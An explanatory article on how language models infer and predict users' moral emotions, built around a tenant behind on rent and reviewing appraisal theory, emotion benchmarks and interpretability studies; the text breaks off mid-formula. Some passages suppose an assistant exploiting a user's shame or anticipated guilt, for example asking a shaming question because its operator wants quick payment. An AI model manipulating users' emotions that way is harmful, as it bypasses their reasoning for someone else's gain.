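# Risks of AI systems that model and anticipate users' moral emotions

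## What are moral emotions, and what does it mean to anticipate them?

Moral emotions are feelings tied to right and wrong or to the welfare of other people, such as anger at a cheat or guilt over a broken promise. Psychologists study them because they are a large part of what makes people follow shared rules. They now matter for AI as well, because language models (systems that learn from text and reply in it) can often infer from a few lines what a person is likely to feel and shape a reply around that guess. An assistant might use the guess to spare the person humiliation or to exploit an emotional vulnerability for someone else's gain.

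A tenant is three weeks late with the rent because they lent the money to a friend, who has not paid it back. The tenant asks an AI assistant to help write to the landlord. Even if the request names no emotions, most readers would expect the tenant to feel anger at the friend, guilt towards the landlord and some shame about the debt.

Survey evidence supports the anger. Dezső and Loewenstein (2012), in *Lenders' blind trust and borrowers' blind spots*, asked 971 people about personal loans they had made and received. Most of the loans caused no misunderstanding. But when a loan was overdue, lenders felt less close to the borrower and trusted them less, and borrowers seemed not to notice, according to a university release, *Researcher documents the pitfalls of personal loans* (2012). How the friend spent the money probably matters too. *The psychology of borrowing and lending* (Angulo, 2024)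 reports that lenders are angrier when borrowers spend a loan on pleasures than on something useful. The guilt and shame are harder to predict because of what those emotions are.

### What makes an emotion moral

Many researchers start from the definition in psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *The Moral Emotions* (2003), which counts an emotion as moral if it is linked to the interests or welfare of society, or at least of people other than the one who feels it. Haidt looks for two features. The first is that the emotion arises easily even when the person has no stake in the event. For example, a stranger who reads about the tenant's friend may well be annoyed on the tenant's behalf. The second is that the emotion pushes people towards acts that help others or uphold the social order.

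Both features come in degrees, so no sharp line separates moral emotions from others, and Haidt calls his own ranking of them highly speculative. The tenant's anger comes partly from losing money, which would annoy anyone, and partly from feeling wronged. Haidt's use of "moral" doesn't imply approval. He includes emotions that lead to shaming, ostracism and murderous revenge, because they too make people enforce rules.

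Jonathan Haidt sorts the moral emotions into four families. The two small ones are compassion for those who suffer and the warm feelings that follow good deeds (gratitude, and being moved by someone's goodness). The two large families are the ones that matter here. People feel anger, disgust and contempt when they condemn others, and guilt, shame and embarrassment about themselves.

| Emotion | What typically sets it off | What it tends to make people do |
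|---|---|---|
| Anger | An unjustified slight or unfair act, against oneself or others | Confront, retaliate, demand redress |
| Disgust | Physical contamination, or conduct that seems degrading | Avoid the person, break off contact |
| Contempt | Someone who falls short of their position or their claims | Show less warmth and respect, mock, ignore |
| Guilt | Harm one has done to someone, above all someone close | Apologise, confess, repair |
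| Shame | A perceived defect in oneself | Hide, withdraw |
| Embarrassment | A social slip or loss of face | Withdraw briefly, try to smooth things over |

The lower half of the table fits Western adults better than other people. Haidt notes that most Asian cultures have no separate words for shame and embarrassment, and that people in one Indonesian community used a single word, *malu*, for what they felt both when they broke a norm and when they were near someone of high rank. A system that sorts feelings into English categories will separate shame from embarrassment even though some of its users don't distinguish them.

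### Contempt, anger and disgust

*The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (Rozin, Lowery and colleagues, 1999) proposed that each of three condemning emotions goes with a particular kind of wrong. Contempt goes with violations of community, meaning duty and hierarchy; anger with violations of autonomy, meaning individual rights and fairness; and disgust with violations of "divinity", the paper's term for purity and sanctity. If this mapping held, it would be fairly easy to predict the emotion by identifying the kind of wrong.

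To test the hypothesis, the researchers gave students in Philadelphia and Hiroshima short descriptions of events, such as someone stealing a purse from a blind person, and asked which facial expression or emotion word suited an onlooker. On average, American students assigned the contempt face to community violations 66% of the time, the anger face to autonomy violations 57% of the time and the disgust face to divinity violations 71% of the time. The Japanese figure was 53% for all three. These rates are well above chance, but many answers did not match the hypothesis.

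Words did worse than faces for contempt. Students picked the word "contempt", or its Japanese equivalent, for only about 27% of community violations, and in almost half of cases they thought none of the three words fitted. People can apparently recognise contempt without having a ready name for it, which is a difficulty for any system that works from text.

Classifying the wrong is also difficult. When Rozin and colleagues asked other students to sort the same events into the three codes, on average only 43% of Americans and 40% of Japanese chose the most popular answer. The researchers had put queue-jumping under autonomy, but both groups of students put it under community. What the tenant's friend did is similarly hard to classify. Keeping someone else's money infringes a right, which points to anger, but letting down a friend is a failure of loyalty, which points to contempt.

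The disgust part of the mapping has drawn the most criticism. Three of the five divinity examples involved rotten meat, a corpse and a worm in an apple, so the students may have been reacting to these rather than to anything immoral. In *CAD or MAD?*, Royzman, Atanasov and colleagues (2014) asked again using examples without physical contamination. They found little nausea, gagging or desire to move away, but considerable desire to retaliate. They concluded that anger is the main response to moral wrongs of every kind.

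Other evidence tends to support the same conclusion. In *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of a small sample of 22 people and traced the overlap between physical and moral disgust to physically disgusting details in the stories. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reports that anger stayed linked to moral judgement when the researchers controlled for disgust, but disgust lost much of its link, though not all, when they controlled for anger.

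Some researchers still think moral disgust is real, but that people feel it toward someone whose character seems fundamentally bad, whichever rule that person broke. This view, which *Different influences of moral violation with and without physical impurity* presents alongside the purity account, would explain the remaining link. When a wrong involves nothing physically revolting, anger seems the safer guess, and a tenant who writes "I'm disgusted with him" may well mean anger. The difference matters because an angry tenant is likely to confront the friend, while a disgusted one is more likely to end the friendship.

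### Guilt and shame

Guilt is feeling bad about something one did, and shame is feeling bad about the person one is or appears to be. *The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank* recounts how the psychologist Helen Block Lewis illustrated the difference by stressing different words in the same sentence: "I did *that* wrong" for guilt and "*I* did that wrong" for shame. The tenant could feel guilt ("I should have told the landlord sooner"), shame ("What sort of adult can't pay the rent?"), or both.

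*Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates guilt from shame more finely. Each participant estimated numbers of dots alongside three other players, who were actors. Participants were told that if anyone got it wrong, another person would receive a painful electric shock, though this victim was fictitious. The participant then chose how many tokens to give the victim. The researchers varied the harm by changing the strength of the shock, and the participant's responsibility by changing how many other players had also made a mistake.

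More harm raised guilt more than shame, with slopes of 0.74 and 0.23. More responsibility raised shame more than guilt, at 0.93 and 0.57. Both feelings went with larger payments, but guilt had roughly twice the effect. Of the eight models that the researchers fitted to the payments, the best was

U(D) = −|κ × (H/W) + η − D|

U, the person's satisfaction with the payment, is highest when D equals κ × (H/W) + η. Here D is the number of tokens paid, H is the level of harm and W is the number of people who erred. The parameter κ measures how strongly a person compensates for harm, and η is a baseline they pay regardless. Because the formula divides blame by the number of people who erred, sharing it lowers the payment. With made-up values of κ = 2 and η = 1, someone who shares the blame for a level-4 shock with one other player pays 5 tokens, and someone who erred alone pays 9. The model predicted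 31% of actual payments, against 9% by chance.

A shock game cannot establish whether that carries over to ordinary life. If it does, the tenant's feelings depend on details an assistant may not have. The tenant is likely to feel guiltier if the late rent caused the landlord to miss a mortgage payment, because the harm is greater. A tenant who thinks the friend is partly to blame is likely to feel they owe less. Closeness also matters, since Haidt places guilt overwhelmingly in close relationships. Guilt is therefore a more reasonable prediction when the landlord lives downstairs than when the landlord is a property company with an online payment portal.

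Guilt and shame are less distinct than in the textbook contrast, where guilt leads people to make amends and shame leads them to hide. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* argues that people can feel either in public or in private, and that either can lead to repair or to self-defence. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues fits this, since shame also went with compensation, though with less of it than guilt did.

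### From recognising a feeling to acting on it

"Anticipating" an emotion can mean several things, and it helps to keep four steps apart.

Recognising an emotion means identifying a feeling that the person has already expressed, as when the tenant writes "I'm furious with my friend".

Inferring an emotion means working out a feeling that the person has not expressed. For example, "I know I should have written earlier" suggests guilt without naming it. Such an inference is based on the person's appraisal, which is their judgment of who caused an event and whether it was fair.

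Predicting concerns a feeling that a reply or event would cause but that does not exist yet. If the assistant asked "Why did you lend out your rent money?", the tenant would probably feel ashamed. Predicting also covers the landlord's feelings, because a letter that blames the friend at length might irritate the landlord.

Acting on the prediction means changing one's behavior because of it. The assistant might leave that question out, or include it if its operator wanted the tenant to feel ashamed and pay quickly.

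Each step is harder to check than the one before. Anyone can compare a recognised feeling with the text, or test an inference by asking the tenant, but a prediction can be tested only if the event happens. When an assistant drops a hurtful sentence because it expects shame, nobody finds out whether the shame would have followed.

### Empathic accuracy

Long before language models, psychologists had a method for measuring empathic accuracy, which is how closely one party's inference about another's feelings matches what that person reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* traces the interest to psychotherapy, where Carl Rogers had argued that good treatment depends on empathy. In an early test from 1949, Rosalind Dymond had two people rate themselves and each other on six traits and guess the other's ratings. Critics pointed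 out that people could do well by relying on stereotypes alone. Someone who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident will often guess a Harvard graduate's self-rating correctly without understanding that graduate. Similarly, an AI system that has learned what late-paying tenants usually feel could guess a tenant's feelings correctly without understanding that tenant.

William Ickes revived the field by testing how well people infer others' passing thoughts and feelings rather than their fixed traits. In his usual procedure, a hidden or unobtrusive camera films two people in an everyday setting such as a waiting room. Each then watches the tape, writes down their own thoughts and feelings during the interaction, and guesses the other person's. Independent raters use a three-point scale to score how closely the guesses match what the other person wrote. Accuracy is low, at about 25–35%,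 and people are also poor judges of their own accuracy.

A variant replaces written answers with a continuous rating. In *It Takes Two*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) filmed people talking about the best and worst events in their lives. The speakers then watched their own recordings and used a slider to rate how they had felt at each moment, from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive). Thirty-three viewers used the same scale to rate how they thought the speaker felt. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match, but individual correlations ranged from −0.82 to 0.99. Some of this variation came from the speakers, as those who described themselves as less expressive were harder to read.

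The slider doesn't distinguish between anger, guilt and shame, because all three sit at its negative end. A viewer could track the tenant's mood perfectly and still not know whether the tenant wanted to shout at the friend or hide from the landlord. Shame is also hard to measure with any method that relies on self-report, because people who feel it tend to conceal it.

Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, later gave the same kind of task to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The models received only the transcripts of recorded personal stories, and they matched or beat 127 students at judging how the speakers had felt.

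Anticipating a person's emotions doesn't require feeling anything oneself. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's state, from affective empathy, which is sharing it. Zaki and colleagues found that viewers who said they readily shared others' emotions were no more accurate overall at judging what speakers felt (the correlation was 0.04), though they were more accurate with very expressive speakers. A swindler can understand a victim's guilt without sharing it, so an accurate guess is not evidence of good intentions. An assistant that only understands the tenant's shame can still use it to help or harm the tenant.

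### Why these emotions give leverage

Moral emotions bear on a person's standing with others, which people will make sacrifices to protect. Zhu and colleagues describe shame as a defence against being devalued by others. Contempt is what the person doing the devaluing feels, and Haidt observes that people afterwards show less consideration to those they hold in contempt. The tenant has reason to worry about both emotions, because the landlord can refuse to renew the lease or give a poor reference.

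Moral emotions also move people to make sacrifices. In a study that Haidt describes, people who watched film scenes of injustice disliked endings in which the victim forgave the wrongdoer and grew from the loss. They preferred endings in which the wrongdoer suffered, knew why, and if possible suffered in public. Guilt can be similarly strong, but it is directed at oneself. Haidt writes that people who feel neglected or mistreated by someone close to them commonly try to make that person feel guilty, and that this strategy is effective.

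Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* points out that people avoid acts they expect to feel guilty about, so a message can work by bringing future guilt to mind, even if the person never comes to feel it. If the tenant is told that the landlord is counting on the money, they might promise the full arrears by Friday and go without groceries to pay it. The message's effect alone doesn't determine whether it manipulates the tenant. It also matters, for example, whether the message bypasses the tenant's reasoning. Shame could instead keep the tenant from sending the letter, leaving the rent a fourth week late.

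## How does a language model infer what a user will feel?

If two tenants were late with the rent because friends had failed to repay them, one could be furious and the other mostly ashamed. Appraisal theory, a psychological account that much of the research on AI and emotion borrows, explains the difference by how each tenant interprets what happened. According to the theory, these interpretations, called appraisals, together produce the emotion. They include who was to blame, whether the event was fair, whether the person wanted it, and whether they could have stopped it.

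*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amy, a student who is rejected by her local state college. If she wanted to go there, she is disappointed. If she is sure she will get in on a second try, she feels motivated instead, and if she thinks her own application was the problem, she may feel regret. The paper represents this as a causal chain in which the outcome and Amy's appraisals of it cause an emotion, and the emotion causes an expression, such as a frown.

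### From the situation to an emotion

To apply the theory to the tenant, a system would start with the facts in the message and then estimate how the tenant sees them. Whom the tenant blames matters most, because it separates anger at the friend from guilt or shame. A friend who never meant to repay will probably cause more anger than one who lost a job. Shame or embarrassment becomes more likely if other people will know, such as parents who guaranteed the lease and will hear about the arrears. Guilt is more likely if the tenant can apologise and pay on Friday, while a debt with no end in sight may feel more like a judgment of the tenant as a person.

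The assistant rarely knows the answers, so it has to allow for several possible readings at once. A formula expresses this:

P(emotion | situation, user) = Σ P(emotion | appraisal) × P(appraisal | situation, user)

The bar means "given", and Σ means the sum over all the appraisals. For each way the user might read the situation, the formula multiplies the chance of that reading by the chance that it leads to the emotion. It assumes that the readings don't overlap and that, once the reading is known, nothing else about the situation affects the emotion. Both assumptions are simplifications. For example, a tenant can blame the friend and themselves at the same time, so readings can overlap.

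Here is the calculation for anger, with invented numbers:

| How the tenant reads it | Chance of anger on this reading | Weight if the friend kept the money | Weight if the friend repaid it and the tenant spent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is to blame | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "I did something wrong" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "I'm an irresponsible person" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Total chance of anger** | | **0.45** | **0.17** |

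In the original story, the sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the friend repaid the money and the tenant spent it, the sum is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.17. The rent is equally late in both stories, but anger is much less likely in the second.

Gandhi and colleagues asked people and models to infer appraisals from emotions as well as emotions from appraisals. If the tenant in the original story writes "I'm furious", the chance that the tenant blames the friend rises from 0.5 to about 0.89, because blaming the friend accounts for 0.40 of the 0.45 chance of anger.

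Textbook theory is an unreliable source for the numbers in the second column. Gandhi and colleagues used theory to assign emotions to scenarios that varied in how safe and how expected an outcome was. The assigned emotion matched the majority choice among participants only 41% of the time, while individual participants agreed with the majority 69% of the time.

### Do models' answers fit the scheme?

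Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text and then to behave as an assistant, without programming it to do this calculation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) argues that keeping track of feelings helps a model even when it is only predicting text, because a frustrated customer words things differently from a satisfied one. The formula is therefore a standard for comparison, and models' behaviour only partly fits it.

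*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares language models with people in detail, using CoRE (Cognitive Representations of Emotions), a benchmark built for the study by a team at Pennsylvania State University. In the revised version, 72 Americans and eight models read scenarios that began "Imagine that you recently..." and ended by naming the emotion. They then rated 17 appraisals of the situation, such as pleasantness and effort, from 1 to 11. Because the scenarios name the emotion, CoRE can show whether a model connects it with the same appraisals as people do, but not whether the model can infer it correctly.

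The models broadly grouped emotions as people did, but distinguished them more sharply. Compared with people's ratings, theirs were closer together for different cases of the same emotion and further apart for different emotions. The models also agreed with one another more than separate groups of people did. When the researchers told models to answer as people of particular backgrounds, individual ratings changed but the pattern stayed the same.

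How a participant differed from others on half of the scenarios correlated with how they differed on the other half (0.66), so people seem to have habits of appraisal rather than differing at random. A model that underestimates this variety will tend to give too much weight to one typical tenant's reading, and to infer an emotion from it too confidently.

An earlier version of the CoRE study, with seven models and 308 scenarios, examined which appraisals best identified each emotion. Agreement between models was highest for guilt, but still weak (an average rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), and lower for anger (0.16) and shame (0.13). Llama 3 assigned relatively little personal responsibility in cases of guilt and shame, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to rate most emotions high on unfairness. Newer models may behave differently, but these results suggest that the choice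 of model could affect whether an assistant predicts grievance or self-blame from the tenant.

Models have had particular trouble with blame. According to *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), every model tested sensibly linked emotions to whether events had helped or hurt a person's goals. But Llama 3's ratings of who was accountable did not differ significantly between emotions. Gemma, Mistral and o3 did better but still didn't reliably match emotions with blame.

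Blame may be hard to agree on. *CAREBench* (2026) compared written explanations of appraisals with reference answers. For all six models and the human baseline, explanations of who was accountable overlapped less with the reference wording than explanations of why the event mattered to the person. Overlap in wording is a crude measure, however, because two explanations can agree without sharing many words.

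### When the user names the feeling first

Users often name a feeling without saying how they see the situation, so a model has to infer it. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested how a named feeling affects a model's judgment of what the person did. They took 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added a feeling to each without changing the act. For instance, someone buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. Seven models rated each version's moral acceptability from 1 to 7.

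Positive feelings generally raised the ratings and negative feelings lowered them. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, shifted most, by an average of +1.21 points for positive feelings and −1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings shifted by only +0.12 and −0.24. The researchers also used groups of near-identical claims, half reasonable and half not. Adding a negative feeling made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of groups, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1.

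Remorse had the opposite effect from other negative feelings and made acts considerably more acceptable. Relief, a positive feeling, could make them less acceptable. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows that a person admits the wrong, which invites forgiveness, while relief suggests that the person expected trouble. If that is right, the models were using a feeling as evidence of how the person sees the act, much like the backwards inference about the furious tenant. A tenant who writes "I feel terrible about the rent" might then get a kinder verdict than one who is relieved to have bought some time, though both owe the same amount.

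That explanation doesn't account for the general drop in the models' ratings when a negative feeling is added, and people may not judge this way. Four human annotators rated 100 of the situations, and their average was 3.82 without a feeling, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Four people who often disagreed can't establish how humans judge in general. Still, on average they did not rate an act lower when a negative feeling was added, so the models' leniency towards remorse may be closer to human judgment than their harshness towards negative feelings as a whole.

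Emotional material can affect a model's moral choices even when it is irrelevant to them. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral dilemmas. In clear-cut cases, negative stories reduced Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30% on average. Much of this drop came from adding any story at all, since the largest gap between negative and neutral stories was only a little over 10%. When GPT-4.1 judged other people's behaviour, the stories made no statistically significant difference. A small model might therefore judge the tenant more harshly because the message also mentions a miserable commute, but larger models seem less prone to this.

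### What happens inside the model

A model's answers can fit the scheme without showing how the model produced them. To find out, interpretability researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They often use a linear probe, a simple formula that they train to detect one property, such as an emotion, from those numbers.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, found something that resembles appraisals. They used a collection of 6,800 accounts of emotional events, whose writers had reported their own feelings and rated 23 appraisals. In Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the researchers located a direction in the activations that corresponds to "other-agency", the sense that someone else caused the event. They then pushed the activations along it:

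x ← x + β × z/‖z‖

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, z is the part of the other-agency direction that the other appraisals don't share, ‖z‖ is its length, and β sets the strength of the push. The model answered "anger" more often with a positive β and "guilt" more often with a negative β. In the worked example, moving weight between the friend's fault and the tenant's own act has a similar effect.

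This is the most direct support for the scheme, but it is narrow. Tak and colleagues analysed only accounts that the model had already labelled correctly, and ran the appraisal experiments on this one small model. The push worked in a middle layer but not in early or late ones. The researchers also accept that the appraisals may accompany the emotions inside the model without causing them.

Sofroniew and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions. They then computed an "emotion vector" for each emotion by averaging the activations from its stories and subtracting the average across all emotions. The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotion words. The "desperate" vector became active when a user with no job or savings described an eviction notice, and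 the "guilty" vector when a user had forgotten their mother's birthday.

An active vector can represent something other than the user's feelings. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active. This reflected the danger of the situation, even though the user was cheerful. Similarly, an active "guilty" vector in the tenant's conversation could reflect the tenant's guilt, the friend's guilt, or just the subject of guilt.

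Vector readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with readings just before the model's reply. The later readings better predicted the reply's emotional tone. The "loving" reading, for example, rose before the reply in every scenario, including one where the user complained that the last answer was useless.

The researchers found something closer to a representation of the user's feeling when they generated dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. The model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. While it writes to the tenant, the "other speaker" directions would therefore carry information about the tenant's emotion. These directions aren't specific to users, because the same ones appeared when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two generic characters.

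Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the model they studied keeps a lasting record of how anyone feels. A probe they trained to find such a record did well on test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. The model may instead draw on earlier text when a person's emotion becomes relevant. When a later phrase referred to a person again, the model's representation of that person's emotion became active again, so the model can probably keep a tenant's shame separate from a landlord's annoyance.

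None of this means that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) criticises even their more modest term, "functional emotions", because human emotions have variable patterns in the brain, whereas the vectors are consistent and discrete. In CoRE, the models' emotion concepts were also tidier than people's.

The formula also depends on the user, and models represent some facts about users. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. Their dashboard showed 19 volunteers the probes' readings while they chatted. Accuracy rose as the conversation went on, reaching 78% after six turns for the three attributes the researchers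 could check.

These representations affected the answers. When the researchers set the chatbot's representation of the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had previously suggested some. Chen and colleagues did not study feelings, but a model that represents the tenant as poor could plausibly predict a different amount of shame, and the tenant would have no way of knowing.

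### What memory, voice and past chats add

Past chats can improve the weights in the formula. If the tenant has blamed themselves for every earlier setback, "I did something wrong" should get a weight above 0.3. The CoRE participants had stable habits, which suggests that such a pattern is worth learning, but doesn't show how well systems learn it.

Memory also supplies facts, such as the friend's promise to repay by a certain date. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a system that stores such facts separately from the "user state", its estimate of the person's present condition. The system infers this state from the conversation so far and the latest message. Part of the inference is p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), the probability of the user's current state (sₜ) given the previous state (sₜ₋₁) and the system's last action (aₜ₋₁). If the assistant has just asked why the tenant lent out the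 rent money, the estimate of shame should go up. A system could run the same calculation on a reply it hasn't sent yet to predict how the user would feel after reading it.

Other systems describe the user's state in words. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which simulates users' mental states to train models, uses a template that records an emotion's strength, target and cause. An entry for the tenant might read "strong anger about the friend because he hasn't repaid the loan". The template also covers trust in the assistant and whether the assistant's last reply dealt with the real concern. It records the user's current state, since a tenant who was angry at the start of the chat may have calmed down.

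An assistant can also infer an emotion from its effects, such as how the user sounds. Gandhi and colleagues added computer-generated faces to some of their scenarios, and tone of voice could provide the same kind of evidence. Suppose an angry tenant is three times as likely to speak in a clipped tone as one who isn't angry (another invented number). Hearing that tone would raise the probability of anger from 0.45 to about 0.71. But the tenant might always talk that way, in which case the tone isn't evidence of anger. The assistant would need recordings of earlier conversations to check.

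## How well do models predict what people in general feel?

Suppose a model reads the tenant's message and infers that the tenant mostly feels guilty. Researchers have used several standards to judge whether an inference like this is correct.

Researchers can check a model's prediction against an expert key, in which psychologists decide, usually from theory, what a person in the situation should feel. They can also ask a group of people what the tenant probably feels and take the most common answer, or have the group rate each feeling on a scale and take the average. Or they can ask the tenant. If the tenant reports being furious and the model predicted something else, the model is wrong about the tenant, even if its prediction matches the answers of the psychologists and nearly everyone else who read the message.

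The tenant's answer is a self-report, and a bystander's guess is an observer label. In *GPT-4 Emulates Average-human Emotional Cognition From A Third-person Perspective*, Tak and Gratch (2024) pointed out that earlier research had not directly examined the difference between predicting what people say they feel and predicting what they think others feel. They found that GPT-4 resembled an average person judging someone else's emotions.

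### Tests with an expert key

Models' most striking scores come from tests that psychologists designed for people. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024), ChatGPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard each scored 97 on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, compared with averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women. Test takers read a series of scenes and describe how they and another person would feel in each. More complex and differentiated descriptions earn higher scores, so a fluent writer can score very well without naming the emotion that most people would feel.

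Multiple-choice tests are stricter. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of them to six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

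Only two of the five tests are about what someone feels. The other three are about what to do, such as how to respond to a colleague who starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. On the two relevant tests the models' lead was smaller, at 18 points instead of 25:

| Test | What people choose | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The likeliest emotion in a short scene, or the likeliest cause of an emotion | 78% | 60% (200 Australian undergraduates) |
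| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test – Blends | The two emotions that a longer story describes | 85% | 67% (180 online workers) |

Some of that lead may reflect knowledge of psychologists' theories, because the designers based the answers on appraisal theory. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for what he feels are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. Joy presumably earns no point, though a real Alfonso might well feel it. In another, a woman is at her favourite band's concert, and the options include both "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and happiness". A person can understand how she feels and still choose the wrong pair. Gandhi and colleagues found with their own scenarios that answers from theory can differ a lot from what most people say.

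Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions and decide the correct answers, then gave people both the new and the original versions. On questions about single emotions, people agreed with ChatGPT's answers 62% of the time and with the psychologists' 63%. On questions about blended emotions, they agreed with ChatGPT only 47% of the time, compared with 68% for the original. People also rated ChatGPT's blended stories as less clear, so poor writing may explain some of the drop. Still, the result is a reason for caution about cases like the tenant's, where anger, guilt and shame are likely to occur together.

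The researchers' summary, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, acknowledges that tidy test scenes don't show how models cope with real conversations. It adds that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and that what seems emotionally intelligent in one culture may be inappropriate in another.

### Agreeing with the majority

Gandhi and colleagues avoided the problem with expert answer keys by treating the most common human answer as correct. They built 1,280 questions from 20 background stories and collected about 20 answers to each question from 567 people. They tested versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 from 2023 and 2024.

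One set of stories varied whether a character got what they wanted and whether they had any control over it. Participants chose the character's emotion from four options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority 62% of the time. An individual participant matched the majority of the others 64% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. On this task, the model was about as good as an ordinary person at giving the typical answer.

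Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with people by an average of 6.9 percentage points across all the tasks, but their performance was uneven. Claude scored 87% at inferring whether a character felt in control, compared with 73% for the average participant. It did worse than the average participant at inferring whether the character saw the outcome as safe, scoring 61% compared with 70%.

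Because the participants' own figure was 64%, a model that always gave the majority's answer would still contradict about a third of them. The participants were also judging the feelings of fictional characters, so no one could check the majority's answer against what a character really felt.

### Matching average ratings

Ratings on a scale allow a finer comparison because they measure how strong a feeling is as well as which one it is. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' ratings of words and images with existing ratings from large groups of people. For words, GPT-4o's average ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. Its ratings of arousal, meaning how calm or activated a word makes people feel, correlated less closely, at 0.79.

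These are high correlations, but rating a single word such as "respectful" for happiness is far simpler than reading a message about unpaid rent. A correlation also ignores the overall level of the ratings. If a model rated everyone's anger exactly two points too low, its correlation with people's ratings would still be 1. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), GPT-4o's pleasantness ratings for 13,914 words correlated highly with people's but were distributed quite differently. An assistant needs to get the level right too, because mild embarrassment and intense shame call for different replies.

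Models also give a poor picture of how much people differ. Ogg and colleagues ran each model 20 times as if it were 20 participants, and the ratings of each item varied less than people's did in every comparison. This is to be expected, because runs of one model differ only by chance, while people have different histories and temperaments. A developer therefore can't treat the spread of a model's repeated answers to a question as the spread of human reactions. Gandhi and colleagues had somewhat more encouraging results. When they drew 20 answers from each model, the mix of answers was closer to people's than an even split between the options was, though an even split is an easy baseline to beat.

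In most of these tasks, people judged words or fictional characters. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, instead used people's reports of their own feelings. The 519 participants came from more than 30 countries, and South Africans were the largest group. Participants watched short video clips and answered questions such as "To what extent does this make you feel guilt?" for 48 emotions and related states, including feeling safe or in control. Ten people rated each clip. The study also used 300 images that already had ratings on eight scales.

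GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. It couldn't process video directly, so the researchers gave it eight still frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. They collected ten sets of answers and averaged them. Suominen also reports results for an older and a newer model:

| Model and date of test | 234 film clips, most with speech | 120 silent clips | 300 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (December 2024 to March 2025) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
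| GPT-4.1 (May 2025) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Grok 4.1 (January 2026) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The figures are correlations with people's average ratings. Grok 4.1 is the newest model in these studies, and it did no better than GPT-4.1, so a newer model doesn't necessarily predict feelings better. These scores also don't show what models released later in 2026 can do.

For comparison, Suominen calculated how well people's ratings predicted one another's. For the median emotion in the film clips, one person's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.43, and the averages of two groups of five people correlated at 0.62. GPT-4.1 reached 0.65. For the silent clips, the figures were 0.61 for one person, 0.79 for groups of five and 0.79 for GPT-4.1. Suominen concludes that the model predicts the average reaction better than a single person does, and at least as well as a group of five.

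The claim about single people is sound, but the claim about groups of five is a little generous. Suominen compared the model with the average of all ten raters, which contains less noise than an average of five and is therefore easier to predict. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate how much steadier an average becomes with more raters, can correct for this:

r₁₀ = 2r₅ / (1 + r₅)

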